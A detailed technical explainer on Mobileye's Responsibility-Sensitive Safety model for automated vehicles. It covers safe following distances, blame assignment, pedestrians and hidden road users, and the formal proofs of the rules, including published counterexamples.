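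Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS defines a situation as dangerous when both distances are below their safe values. Cars driving side by side are too close lengthwise, but this is harmless while the sideways distance is safe, just as a car can follow another in the same lane while the lengthwise distance is safe.

The blame time is the moment a situation becomes dangerous. The October 2018 version of the paper mostly calls it the "danger threshold time". Usually, one distance is already unsafe before the blame time, and the other becomes unsafe at that moment. The distance that became unsafe last determines the proper response. If it was the lengthwise distance, the car must brake lengthwise, and if it was the sideways distance, the car must stop drifting sideways. If both distances become unsafe at the same instant, the paper's definition requires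 both responses, whereas *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) requires only the lengthwise one.

In RSS, who has to act depends on which distance, lengthwise or sideways, became unsafe last. If the ego vehicle gets too close to the car it is following, the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, so the ego vehicle must brake. If a neighbour drifts towards the ego vehicle, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so the neighbour must stop drifting. The ego vehicle, which is already driving straight, only has to avoid moving towards the neighbour.

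For two cars travelling in the same direction, the lengthwise proper response has the following parts:

- For the response time ρ after the blame time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a.
- After that, it must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped.
- If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must not set off.
- The front car may brake, but no harder than B.

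In the sideways response, both cars may accelerate sideways at up to α during the response time. They must then brake sideways at β or harder until their sideways speed is zero, and after that neither may move towards the other. A real car can't switch instantly from sideways braking to driving straight, so it may brake harder at first and straighten out gradually, as long as it drifts no further in total than it would have under steady braking at β.

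### Two cut-ins

In both examples below, the ego vehicle is driving straight at 25 metres per second, and another car at the same speed moves into its lane from the left. All values are the same as above.

In the first example, the other car is 60 metres ahead when it moves into the ego vehicle's lane. The sideways distance becomes unsafe, but 60 metres is more than the safe lengthwise distance of 50.4 metres, so the situation is not dangerous and neither car has to respond. The other car then brakes at 8 m/s², and about 0.4 seconds later the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe too. That moment is the blame time, and because the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, the ego vehicle must respond. If it holds its speed for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops about 4 metres short of the other car. If it brakes too late and hits the other car, it is responsible, even though the other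 car cut in.

In the second example, the other car is only 20 metres ahead, already an unsafe lengthwise distance, when it starts to move across at 1 metre per second. The situation becomes dangerous when the sideways gap falls below 1.12 metres. Because the sideways distance became unsafe last, the other car must stop drifting. If it keeps drifting for the 0.3 seconds allowed and then brakes sideways at 0.8 m/s², its sideways motion stops with about 20 centimetres of the sideways gap left. The situation is then no longer dangerous, and the ego vehicle never had to brake.

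But if the other car is still coming after 0.3 seconds, it is breaking the rules, and the fifth common-sense rule of RSS then requires the ego vehicle to make an evasive manoeuvre if a suitable one exists. To find one, the ego vehicle assumes that the other car will keep its current acceleration, or its current speed if it isn't accelerating. A suitable manoeuvre avoids a collision under that assumption and ends the dangerous situation. It must also stay within the normal limits on acceleration and braking, and respect the ego vehicle's proper response to every other road user.

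In this case, braking is enough. If the ego vehicle starts to brake at 4 m/s² as soon as the other car breaks the rules, it slows to 20.4 m/s in a little over a second. By then the gap has grown to 22.6 metres and the safe distance has shrunk to 22.5 metres, so the other car can finish its cut-in safely. A car behind the ego vehicle should be able to avoid hitting it, because that car's own safe distance allows for the ego vehicle braking at up to 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle steered away instead, it might have to cross a lane marking. Mobileye allows the car to break such a traffic rule to avoid a crash, provided it doesn't cause another.

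Evasive manoeuvres are less reliable than the rest of RSS because each is planned around a single guess about the other car's path, whereas the safe distances hold for anything that car may do within its limits. According to Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, which documents an open-source library of RSS checks, the library did not yet implement evasive manoeuvres and so could not handle this kind of improper behaviour.

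Responsibility can also fall on both cars. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes a car that pulls into the oncoming lane to overtake. If it pulls out too close to an oncoming car, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, and only the overtaking car has to respond. If it pulls out while the oncoming car is far away, the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe last. Both cars must then brake, and if neither does, both are responsible for the crash.

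### What the theorem says, and why it is true

The best-known claim about RSS is that a car that obeys its constraints is never responsible for a collision. In the October 2018 version, this is true by definition, because a road user is responsible for an accident if it did not comply with its proper response. Showing that the definition is reasonable requires a mathematical proof that obeying the constraints prevents collisions.

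Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with a single lane. They prove that a rear car which always makes the proper response never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. Their proof is by induction over a series of moments at which the situation is not dangerous:

1. The series begins when the rear car first sets off. The proper response forbids it to set off in a dangerous situation, so the situation at that moment is not dangerous.
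2. From any moment in the series, either the situation stays free of danger for ever or there is a next blame time. In the first case there can be no collision, since a collision requires a dangerous situation.
3. In the second case, the distance at the blame time is just at the edge of being safe. By the definition of a safe distance, the rear car can make its proper response all the way to a stop without hitting the front car.
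4. The response ends when the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If the distance is safe, this is the next moment in the series. If the rear car has stopped, it must wait until the situation is no longer dangerous, and the next moment comes when it sets off again.

No collision happens between consecutive moments in the series, so no collision ever happens, by the same induction used for a car driving toward a wall.

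The proof for a road with several lanes follows the same steps for each pair of cars, but it requires both cars to cooperate. After a blame time, the proper responses continue until the situation is no longer dangerous or the cars have stopped closing in on each other, either lengthwise or sideways. So if every car on the road complies, there are no collisions. When two cars in full view of each other collide, at least one of them must therefore have broken its constraints, and it was the other car if the ego vehicle complied. Where something blocks the view, a crash may have no clearly responsible party.

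The two results protect the ego vehicle to different degrees. Following the rules is enough for the ego vehicle to avoid a collision with a car ahead that stays within its limits. When a car beside it drifts towards it, the ego vehicle depends on the other driver, and the cars will collide if that driver ignores the rules and there is no room for an evasive manoeuvre.

Because of the response time, RSS can also run without checking the planner's proposed action. The safe distance already assumes that the ego vehicle will do the worst thing it is allowed to do for the next ρ seconds. Intel explains that its library therefore checks only the current situation. The planner may take any valid action while the situation is safe, but once it becomes dangerous, the library limits the lengthwise and sideways acceleration that the planner can command. This is simpler than predicting the result of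 each proposal, but more cautious, because it assumes the worst case during the response time even if the planner intends to brake.

### Why the car can check its neighbours one at a time

RSS compares the ego vehicle with each nearby vehicle separately, works out the proper response for each pair, and then applies all the resulting limits together. For example, the proper response to one car might require the ego vehicle to brake at 4 m/s² or harder, while the response to another only forbids it to accelerate faster than 2 m/s². Braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. In general, the ego vehicle's acceleration must not exceed the lowest of the upper limits.

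Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shaped calculation because it considers the ego vehicle's relation to each neighbour but not the neighbours' effects on one another. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of cars rather than the number of possible combinations. The driving simulator CARLA uses Intel's library this way, creating one situation for each object around the ego vehicle and combining the results into an overall response.

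This works only because the individual limits never conflict. Suppose RSS also required the ego vehicle to speed up a little when another car approached it quickly from behind. If the car ahead was braking at the same time, the ego vehicle would have to speed up and slow down at once. To settle the conflict, it would have to consider all the cars together, which takes more computation and would need a different proof. RSS avoids this by making the rear car responsible for braking and never requiring a car to accelerate forwards to escape from one behind it.

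RSS defines the proper response relative to the road, not the position of the other car. The ego vehicle brakes along its own lane and brings its sideways speed relative to that lane to zero, which it can do however many cars are nearby. A rule requiring it to steer away from any car that came too close would fail if there were one on each side, because steering away from one would mean steering towards the other.

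Where two roads meet, "straight ahead" can mean different things to different drivers, so a car might have to go straight along one route to satisfy one neighbour and follow the curve of another route to satisfy a second. RSS avoids this conflict by expressing every limit on the ego vehicle in terms of that vehicle's own route. In a car park with no lanes, the proper response is to brake while roughly keeping to the current curve. This response also doesn't depend on where the other cars are.

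### Responsibility and legal fault

RSS uses "responsible" as a technical term for a road user that broke the limits of its proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that the model formalises common-sense judgement, not legal blame. They give the example of a car that runs a red light in front of a self-driving car with a green light. RSS requires the self-driving car to stop if it has time. If it has time but doesn't stop, it shares responsibility for the crash, even though the other driver broke the law.

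To show that RSS agrees with common sense, Mobileye applied it to a list of 37 crash types from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which together cover about 99.4 percent of light-vehicle crashes. Mobileye left out the types that involve only one vehicle, such as loss of control or a collision with a stationary object, and argued that RSS assigns responsibility in the rest as a person would. This is a useful check that the definitions cover common situations, but Mobileye itself decided both how RSS would assign responsibility and how people would.

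Mobileye acknowledges one disagreement between RSS and human judgement. If a car pulls out without right of way but leaves enough room for a second car that has priority to brake, and the second car hits it anyway, RSS may hold only the second car responsible. Most people would also put some of the blame on the first. Mobileye replies that RSS is deliberately strict with the self-driving car and never clears it when human judgement would find it at fault. That is a good answer when the self-driving car has priority, but when the self-driving car is the one that pulls out, RSS clears it of a crash for which many people would partly blame it.

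Some supporters expect RSS to help settle legal liability. Hasuo argues that the party who broke the RSS principles can be held liable, and that a record of compliance would be strong evidence that a car acted responsibly. Manufacturers have an interest in this because they face unclear and possibly very large liabilities. Shashua, quoted in Xconomy, goes further and says that if the company can show there was no sensing mistake, the other driver is to blame. A court need not accept either argument. It could find, for example, that the assumed braking limits were unreasonable for an icy road, or that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier than RSS requires.

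Shashua's condition about sensing matters even within RSS. If perception misses the car ahead, the ego vehicle doesn't brake and so fails to make the proper response. Under RSS it is then responsible for the crash, even though the checker worked as designed.

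## How do the rules treat crossings, pedestrians and hidden road users?

The safe distances of RSS assume that everyone nearby is following the same road and so shares the same lengthwise and sideways directions. This assumption fails where routes cross, in car parks, which have no lanes, and for pedestrians, who can set off in any direction. The car must also allow for hidden road users, whose position and speed it doesn't know.

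### Where two routes cross

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a T-junction where the side road has a stop sign. Suppose a car is coming up the side road at 10 metres per second. Relative to the main road's lanes, all of that speed is sideways. The formula for safe sideways distance is meant for cars drifting within or between lanes, and it assumes gentle sideways braking. With the example values for cars driving side by side, it gives a safe distance of 66 metres. Drivers on the main road would have to slow down for a car that far up the side road as if it were cutting in, even though it is going to stop at the sign.

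RSS instead looks at how far each car is from the crossing and which route has priority. In Mobileye's account, the lengthwise distance between two cars on crossing routes is safe if any one of these conditions holds:

- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route.
- The car without priority is closer to the crossing, and would stay closer even if it braked as hard as possible while the other car used its full response time and then braked at b.
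- The cars can't be at the crossing at the same time. RSS works out the earliest and latest moments at which each could arrive, and checks that the two intervals don't overlap.

With the earlier values for response time, acceleration and braking (0.3 seconds, 2 m/s², and between 4 and 8 m/s²), the car on the side road needs 17 metres to stop. While it is more than 17 metres away, traffic on the main road can ignore it. If it reaches that point when a car on the main road is already close, the car on the side road must brake.

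Now suppose the side-road car has slowed to 2 metres per second and is edging out, with 1 metre to go. It is no longer guaranteed to stop in time. If a main-road car approaching at 15 metres per second is still at least 36 metres from the crossing, the distance is safe and the side-road car may pull out. When the gap becomes unsafe, the main-road car must brake, even though it has priority. A self-driving car can therefore merge into dense traffic, as long as it pulls out only in front of drivers who have room to stop.

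When neither car can be sure of stopping before the crossing, the rules compare the times when each could be in it. Suppose two cars approach at 15 metres per second, one 5 metres from the crossing and the other 22. The nearer car will clear a 3-metre lane within about 1.3 seconds even if it brakes as hard as possible, and the other can't arrive in less than 1.6. If the times when the two cars could be in the crossing begin to overlap, both drivers have to brake, unless one can get out of the way by changing lanes.

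These conditions also give a precise meaning to the common-sense rule that right of way is given, not taken. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car stuck in a junction when its light is red. If priority alone decided responsibility, a driver with a green light could hit the stuck car and not be responsible. Under RSS, priority settles who should wait only while the driver without it is still able to wait. The stuck car is closer to the crossing and can't clear it, so the driver with the green light must brake.

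Intel's safety-checking library relies on other software to determine, for every pair of cars, whether they are on the same road and which has priority at a junction. A misread traffic light would therefore make the library apply the wrong rule.

### Car parks and other open areas

Where there are no lanes, RSS compares whole paths. A car moves in a circle when its steering wheel is held still, and in normal driving neither its speed nor the tightness of the circle changes abruptly. RSS uses these limits to calculate two sets of possible paths for each car. The braking set contains the paths it could take if it brakes after the response time, and the continuing set contains those it could take if it carries on, doing anything from full braking to full acceleration.

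Suppose car A is following car B across an empty car park. The distance between them is safe if A can avoid B by braking, whatever path B takes as it carries on. If B braked and A carried on, A could hit B, so when the distance becomes unsafe, A must brake and B may continue. When two cars are heading towards each other, it isn't enough for only one of them to brake. The distance is then safe only if the areas the two cars could cover while braking don't overlap, and both cars must brake when it becomes unsafe.

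Two cars stopped nose to nose would be stuck for ever if neither could set off while the situation was dangerous, so RSS lets a stopped car drive away from the other, within a fixed angle of the direction directly away from it. If a car has several neighbours and no direction is allowed for all of them, Intel's library makes the car brake. Intel warns that the library simplifies the sets of paths to save computing time, which may cause invalid responses.

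### Pedestrians

RSS handles pedestrians in much the same way, with different limits on their movement. It assumes that a pedestrian may turn during the response time but then continues in a straight line, and that someone standing still might set off in any direction. Pedestrians have priority on a residential street, while cars have it on a road with a pavement where drivers don't normally expect people to run out. At a crossing with lights, priority changes with the lights.

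Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person standing in a residential street has a response time of 0.5 seconds and accelerates and brakes at no more than 2 m/s². In half a second the person can move 25 centimetres and reach 1 m/s, and then needs another 25 centimetres to stop. The car must therefore be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from the person.

For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres using the same limits, but the correct figure is about 5.2 metres. The runner covers about 1.6 metres during the response time, speeding up from 2.8 to 3.8 metres per second, and another 3.6 metres while stopping. The error is still in the October 2018 version. A response time of 1.5 seconds would give 15 metres, but it would also raise the distance for the person standing still from half a metre to 4.5 metres.

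At a crossing with lights, a car on green may drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting on red. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has a safe distance (about 30 metres at 50 km/h), the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out later and the car can't avoid them, the car isn't responsible, but it must still make an evasive manoeuvre if one exists. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in about 16 metres, so if the pedestrian stepped out 12 metres ahead, the car would still be moving at about 30 km/h when it hit them.

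Researchers have given this part of RSS less attention than the rules for cars. *Vulnerable Road Users in Structured Environments with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2021) noted that no one had yet analyzed the rules for unmarked areas, especially as they apply to pedestrians.

### Road users out of sight

In RSS, the exposure time is the moment when a hidden road user first comes into view. The ordinary rules apply from then on, but the situation may already have been dangerous for a while. Suppose the ego vehicle is leaving a car park and can't see up the narrow street it is joining. However slowly it creeps out, a hidden car travelling fast enough would be too close by the time it appeared, so the ego vehicle could never leave if it had to allow for any speed.

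RSS therefore lets the ego vehicle assume an upper limit on a hidden car's speed. In the paper's example, the speed limit is 30 km/h and the assumed limit is 60 km/h. With the same values as before, a car at 60 km/h needs 42 metres to stop, so the ego vehicle should be able to see about that far before it enters the other car's path. If it assumed 30 km/h, 13 metres would be enough. The ego vehicle isn't responsible for a collision with a hidden car that was going faster than the assumed limit. In return, it must keep to the limits that others assume when they can't see it.

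In *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users*, Gassmann, Dey and colleagues (2022) applied this rule in a simulator. Their software finds the stretches of lane that the car can't see and places virtual vehicles at the edge of each. The checker treats these vehicles as real. On a motorway, the danger is a slow-moving hidden vehicle. From recorded traffic, they estimated that an assumed speed of 87 km/h covers 99.73 percent of cases, 68 km/h covers 99.99 percent and 20 km/h covers 99.9999 percent. For a car travelling at 90 km/h, those speeds give safe distances of about 53, 67 and 88 metres. None of these speeds covers someone driving the wrong way.

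Cars can also hide other cars. If the ego vehicle is following another car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment around a stationary one, the ego vehicle may have no room to stop. It could rule this out only by always keeping its full braking distance, which is 45 metres at 30 m/s even with braking of 10 m/s². Drivers on motorways often keep much less. RSS lets the ego vehicle assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that assumption is wrong and the ego vehicle can't steer clear, nobody is clearly responsible for the crash, because the driver who broke the rules wasn't involved in it.

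Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that there would still be no collisions if everyone followed these rules, since the car ahead would have braked in time. But their proof covers only views blocked by another road user, not by buildings, although a building blocks the view in one of the paper's examples.

### Driving past parked cars

A child who runs out from between parked cars may come into view when the car is only 30 centimetres away along the road. On a residential street the child has priority. To be able to stop before reaching the child's path, the car would have to drive at less than 1 metre per second, slower than walking. The paper reaches this conclusion using the mistaken 15 metres, but 5.2 metres gives the same result for a car passing 3 metres from the parked cars.

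As a compromise, an earlier version of the paper proposed that the car isn't responsible for the collision if it doesn't accelerate during the response time, then brakes at b or harder, and has a lower average speed than the child between the exposure time and the collision.

Let x be the sideways distance from the car to the parked cars, and y the distance along the road between the car and the child when the child appears. A car with speed v needs a distance D = vρ + v²/(2b) to stop. The comparison is least favourable to the car if the collision happens just as it stops. By then the car has travelled D, and the child has travelled at least √(x² + (D − y)²) in the same time. The child's average speed is therefore higher if

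D² < x² + (D − y)², or equivalently D < (x² + y²)/(2y).

The right-hand side is smallest when y = x, and its value there is x. So the car satisfies the condition wherever the child appears, provided that D is less than x. In other words, it must be able to stop within its own sideways distance from the parked cars. Solving vρ + v²/(2b) = x gives the speed limit:

v = b(−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x/b)).

With x = 3 metres, b = 4 m/s² and ρ = 0.3 seconds, the limit is about 3.8 metres per second, or 14 km/h. At 1 metre from the parked cars, it falls to 1.9 metres per second.

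The rule limits the car's speed at impact but doesn't prevent every collision. The car never speeds up after the child appears, so its speed at impact can't be higher than its average speed, which is lower than the child's. If the child is running at 10 km/h, the car hits the child at less than 10 km/h.

These speeds are close to what engineers choose today. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a scripted driver for scenes in which a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstacle. The driver slows to 4 metres per second before reaching the obstacle, reacts after half a second and brakes at up to 8 m/s². The RSS formula also gives exactly 4 metres per second for that reaction time, that braking rate and a gap of 3 metres.

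The October 2018 version drops the formula for hidden road users and lets the car assume a limit on the sideways speed of anyone it can't see. For pedestrians, this means the car may assume that a hidden one won't cut in. How much the car must slow down now depends on the chosen limit, and with a limit near zero it needn't slow down at all. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) opens with a driver who has a foot over the brake when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The newer assumption may not require that sort of caution, although the old formula does.

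### When pedestrians don't follow the rules

Under the main theorem of RSS, there are no collisions if every road user complies, but pedestrians don't comply. The limit of 2 m/s² on their acceleration is plausible, since even Usain Bolt reaches only about 3.1 m/s². The assumption about how they react is much less plausible. The half-metre around a standing pedestrian is enough only if someone who starts to move begins to stop half a second later, and a person looking at a phone may keep walking. A car at 30 km/h can take 2.5 seconds to stop under the rules, and in that time the person could walk 3 metres. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out collisions on a street with pedestrians, even if every car follows RSS and every sensor works perfectly. A car could even drive recklessly near pedestrians while complying with RSS, if its assumptions about them were wrong.

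RSS guarantees only that the car won't cause a collision, which is roughly what people mean by a safe driver. No car can stop for somebody who steps out too late. RSS requires the car to give way in residential streets, and to brake for anyone who steps into the road at a safe distance, whether or not they have priority.

This is right about what RSS claims, and it means that the missing guarantee is not a defect specific to RSS. But the narrower claim is true by definition, and it protects pedestrians only as far as the assumptions about them are reasonable, which is what is in dispute. The answer also depends on who should bear the risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) argues that drivers have a special responsibility to protect pedestrians, because the mass and speed of vehicles create almost all of the danger. On that view, comparing a car's average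 speed with a running child's is a poor way to decide which of them is responsible. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a car departs from the proper response and other road users benefit. For example, a driver who brakes harder than B to save a child has broken the rule that protects the car behind.

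A checker can rely less on pedestrians' cooperation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes one that assumes a pedestrian may move 1 metre in any direction every half-second. It prevents the car from exceeding 2 metres per second within 5 metres of a pedestrian who is nearer the crosswalk than the car is. Bad behaviour by a pedestrian can't break this guarantee, but a child running at 10 km/h could, because the model assumes pedestrians move more slowly than that. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) aims for a high probability of staying safe over the long term and doesn't assign responsibility. The parked-car formula also works when pedestrians misbehave, since the car's speed at impact stays below the child's average speed whatever path the child takes. The 2018 version of RSS replaced this formula with an assumption, which made RSS more dependent on pedestrians behaving well.

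## Have the rules been proved, and under what assumptions?

Researchers have proved several of the RSS rules, some with software that checks every step. The proofs cover cars following one another, meeting head-on or driving side by side, as well as one response to oncoming traffic during a turn and one manoeuvre for pulling over. Each proof depends on assumptions about what other drivers do and what the car can detect, and holds only for the traffic situation it describes.

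### A condition to check and a response to carry out

Hasuo restates RSS in a form that suits mathematical proof. Each rule pairs a condition C on current positions and speeds with a proper response P that the car can begin at that moment and continue, typically until it stops. In the rule for following another car, C requires the gap to be larger than the safe distance, and P is to start braking at rate b within the response time ρ.

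A rule has to meet two requirements:

- **Safety:** if C is true and the car carries out P from then on, there is no collision.
- **Responsibility:** if C is true when the car begins P, the car keeps to the five common-sense rules of RSS while it carries out P.

The second requirement excludes responses that work only by forcing someone else to react. If a car avoided the vehicle ahead by swerving sharply into the next lane, and the driver there always braked in time, the response would meet the safety requirement but would still be a reckless cut-in.

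Hasuo then defines a whole drive as compliant with a list of rules if, at every moment, either some rule's condition holds or the car is carrying out a rule's response that it began while that rule's condition held. The theorem is that if every rule on the list meets the safety requirement, a compliant drive contains no collision.

The proof is short. If a condition holds at some moment, there is no collision at that moment, because the safety requirement covers the response from its first instant. If the car is partway through a response, the same requirement covers the rest of it. The clause about when the response began is essential, because a car that starts braking only after the gap has become too small does what P demands but does not comply, and it may crash.

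### Each car's guarantee is another car's assumption

Every safety proof has to assume something about other drivers, and Hasuo takes these assumptions from the same five common-sense rules that the ego vehicle must obey. The safety proof for one car can assume whatever behavior the responsibility requirement guarantees from other cars.

Suppose three cars are driving in one lane, with the earlier example values of 4 m/s² for the required braking rate b and 8 m/s² for the hardest braking rate B. The middle car's safety proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s², and the rear car's proof assumes the same of the middle car. When the front car brakes, the middle car may have to brake at 4 m/s² or more for its own safety and at 8 m/s² or less for the safety of the car behind, and it can do both. But if the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the middle car loses its guarantee.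 It may have to brake just as hard to avoid a crash, and then the rear car loses its guarantee too.

The safety requirement is precise enough to prove, but the responsibility requirement isn't, because the five common-sense rules are informal. Hasuo therefore argues only informally that the rule for following another car meets the responsibility requirement. The safety theorem covers two of the common-sense rules, since it ensures that the car doesn't hit the one in front and avoids the crash it could have avoided. The other three don't arise with two cars in a single lane.

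### Writing common sense as logic

*Algorithmic Ethics* tries to make the common-sense rules exact using deontic logic, a logic for statements about what someone ought to or may do. It leaves out the rules about limited visibility and about preventing any crash you can, because both are too vague to formalise.

The rule that right of way is given, not taken, is also difficult. One natural version is that a car ought not to drive through a junction unless everyone else has given way to it. But if the car is sliding on a wet road and can't avoid driving through, the logic implies that it ought to make everyone else give way, which it can't do. *Algorithmic Ethics* adopts a weaker version, in which a car that has not received right of way ought to stay out of the junction. It also adds a duty on the drivers as a group to give right of way to somebody, since otherwise they could all wait forever.

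RSS checks the ego vehicle against one neighbour at a time, so it leaves out crashes between other road users. If the ego vehicle brakes repeatedly and the driver behind does the same, a third car may run into the second. In this logic, choosing not to refrain from something is equivalent to doing it, so the paper concludes that RSS permits a car to facilitate such a crash.

Under the RSS rules, the third driver is responsible for the crash because they should have kept a safe distance, but the ego vehicle could still have prevented it by driving more smoothly. The RSS rule about preventing crashes might forbid the ego vehicle's abrupt driving, depending on whether the rule covers crashes between other vehicles. The paper sets aside this rule and one other as too vague, so the criticism applies more clearly to the precisely defined part of RSS than to its stated intentions.

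### A collision in the middle of braking

Unstated assumptions can also undermine the safety requirement, even in the simplest rule. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), part of a joint project with Intel, reports cases where two cars that satisfy the formula for the distance to the car in front would collide partway through braking.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The front car brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car has better brakes and slows at 8 m/s², but only after a response time of one second, during which it holds its speed. The original formula gives 20 + 25 − 50 = −5 metres, which counts as zero, so it asks for no gap at all. The cars actually move as follows:

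| Time | Front car's speed | Rear car's speed | Front car has travelled | Rear car has travelled | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 s | 16 m/s | 20 m/s | 18 m | 20 m | 2 m |
| 2 s | 12 m/s | 12 m/s | 32 m | 36 m | 4 m |
| 3.5 s | 6 m/s | 0 m/s | 45.5 m | 45 m | −0.5 m |
| 5 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 50 m | 45 m | −5 m |

The rear car gains 2 metres on the front car during the response time and another 2 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a starting gap of 4 metres. If the cars start 3 metres apart, the formula predicts that they will come to rest 8 metres apart, but they collide between 1 and 2 seconds later.

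The formula fails here because it compares only where the two cars stop. That comparison is enough only if b is smaller than B, an assumption of the original proof that Hasuo calls crucial. In the example, b is larger than B.

The correction applies when the rear car brakes better than the front one and is also the faster car at the end of the response time. Let v and u be the starting speeds of the rear and front cars, and a the rear car's acceleration during the response time. At the end of that time, the rear car is faster by

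w = v − u + (a + B)ρ.

The gap must then be at least as large as the original formula requires, and also at least

d = (v − u)ρ + (a + B)ρ²/2 + w²/(2(b − B)).

The first two terms are the distance lost during the response time, and the last is the distance lost from then until the speeds match. In the example, w is 4 metres per second, and d is 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 metres. If the front car stops before the speeds match, the formula gives a larger distance than necessary, which is safe.

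The counterexample doesn't refute the theorem, because it breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. The problem never arises if b is always set below B. But a designer who wants to shorten following distances might set B to the real braking limit of the vehicle ahead, perhaps a loaded lorry with poor brakes, and b to that of a car with good ones. The formula would still produce a distance, but it would be incorrect.

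### Proofs that a computer has checked

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof written in it and rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption. The early proofs of RSS were not checked this way. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* that all of these proofs were done by hand and some were only sketches.

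Roohi and colleagues hoped that fully automatic tools could do better. They stated the basic RSS rules for a straight road in exact terms, found a few inconsistencies in the original, and set five challenge problems. Four concern whether the cars stay safe and whether they make progress, with and without small errors. The fifth concerns what the rules still achieve when some cars don't follow them. They then considered nine tools built to verify systems of this kind and found that none could express the problems.

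The successes came from proof assistants, where a person supplies the main idea. Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They first found that the original pen-and-paper proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. The proof takes one short interval at a time and relies on the claim that two braking cars can't have collided during an interval if the front car is ahead at both its start and its end. In general they can, because the rear car can overtake the front car and drop back within the interval. This is the same oversight as in the mid-braking collision, on a smaller scale.

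Their own proof uses a quantity that stays under control at every step. Suppose both cars began braking now, with no response time, the rear car at b and the front car at B. The difference between their stopping distances is

m = v²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. The proof shows that if the gap is larger than m at the start of a short time step, it is larger than the new value of m at the end. With both cars at 25 metres per second and the example values, m is about 39 metres, while the safe distance is 50.4 metres. The gap can fall below the safe distance while the rear car responds, but it never falls below m, and so the cars never touch.

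The proof takes 700 lines. Extending it to any number of cars in a lane takes about 100 more, so the original claim that the proof would extend easily was right for that case. The claim was wrong for sideways gaps. Cars moving lengthwise in this model never reverse, but cars drifting sideways can go either way, and the sideways proof needs 64 separate cases. Crisafulli and colleagues proved the lengthwise and sideways rules separately. They left roads where both directions matter at once, including curves and crossings, to future work.

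They also list the assumptions behind RSS that the original leaves implicit:

- Every car knows the exact position, speed and acceleration of every other car at certain moments.
- A car's acceleration is exactly what its driving software chose, with no disturbance from outside.
- No car mistakes one kind of road user for another.
- Every driver follows the same rules.
- Everyone drives in a lane and stays in it.

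The first and third are assumptions about perception, so a computer-checked proof protects against perception errors no better than a handwritten one.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the lengthwise rules with a different tool, KeYmaera X, which handles programs that control continuous motion. Like the Isabelle proof, their proof for cars travelling in the same direction relies on the fact that the rear car's stopping point never passes the front car's. They also covered cars driving towards each other, in a version where both must brake at the same minimum rate. They left the sideways rule open, because a car can change its sideways direction without stopping first.

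Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the standard safe distance, which allows for the hardest acceleration during the response time, is as short as it can be. If the cars start even slightly closer, some behaviour within the rules ends in a collision. In another of the Isabelle results, Crisafulli and colleagues prove that a shorter distance is safe when it is based on the acceleration that the rear car actually chooses, so the checker has to test each proposal.

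The reduction in distance depends on the response time. Crisafulli and colleagues calculate that with a response time of one second, a car holding a steady 110 km/h would need 69 metres instead of 90. With a response time of 0.03 seconds, which they take as typical for an automated car, it would need 39 metres instead of 40. The improvement is therefore more useful for warning human drivers than for controlling automated cars.

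A proof about equations doesn't guarantee that the software in a car follows them. Strauss and Mitsch narrow this gap by translating their verified model into Python, with a proof that the translation can't introduce new behaviour. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, although real computers round numbers. They also generate monitors that compare a running program with the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller accelerated for one time step too long, which led to a crash. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the crash.

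Crisafulli and colleagues use their proof to choose road tests. Each case that needed its own argument becomes a kind of situation to test on a real car. The rule about following another car gives four kinds of test. In all four, the gap to the car ahead is between m and the safe distance, and the car must brake.

### Stopping where the car needs to stop

The rules above guarantee that a car avoids a collision, but not that it reaches its goal. This matters when an automated car has to leave the road, because a car that stops safely in a traffic lane still blocks traffic. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) builds on goal-aware RSS, an extension of RSS that addresses both avoiding collisions and reaching the goal.

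Goal-aware RSS uses a program logic, which is a set of rules for deriving facts about what a program does. Each statement in the logic consists of a program and three conditions: one that is true at the start, one that is true at the end, and one that is true throughout. For an RSS rule, the program is the proper response, the starting condition is C, and the condition that holds throughout is that there is no collision. The end condition can describe the goal, such as standing still at a particular place on the hard shoulder.

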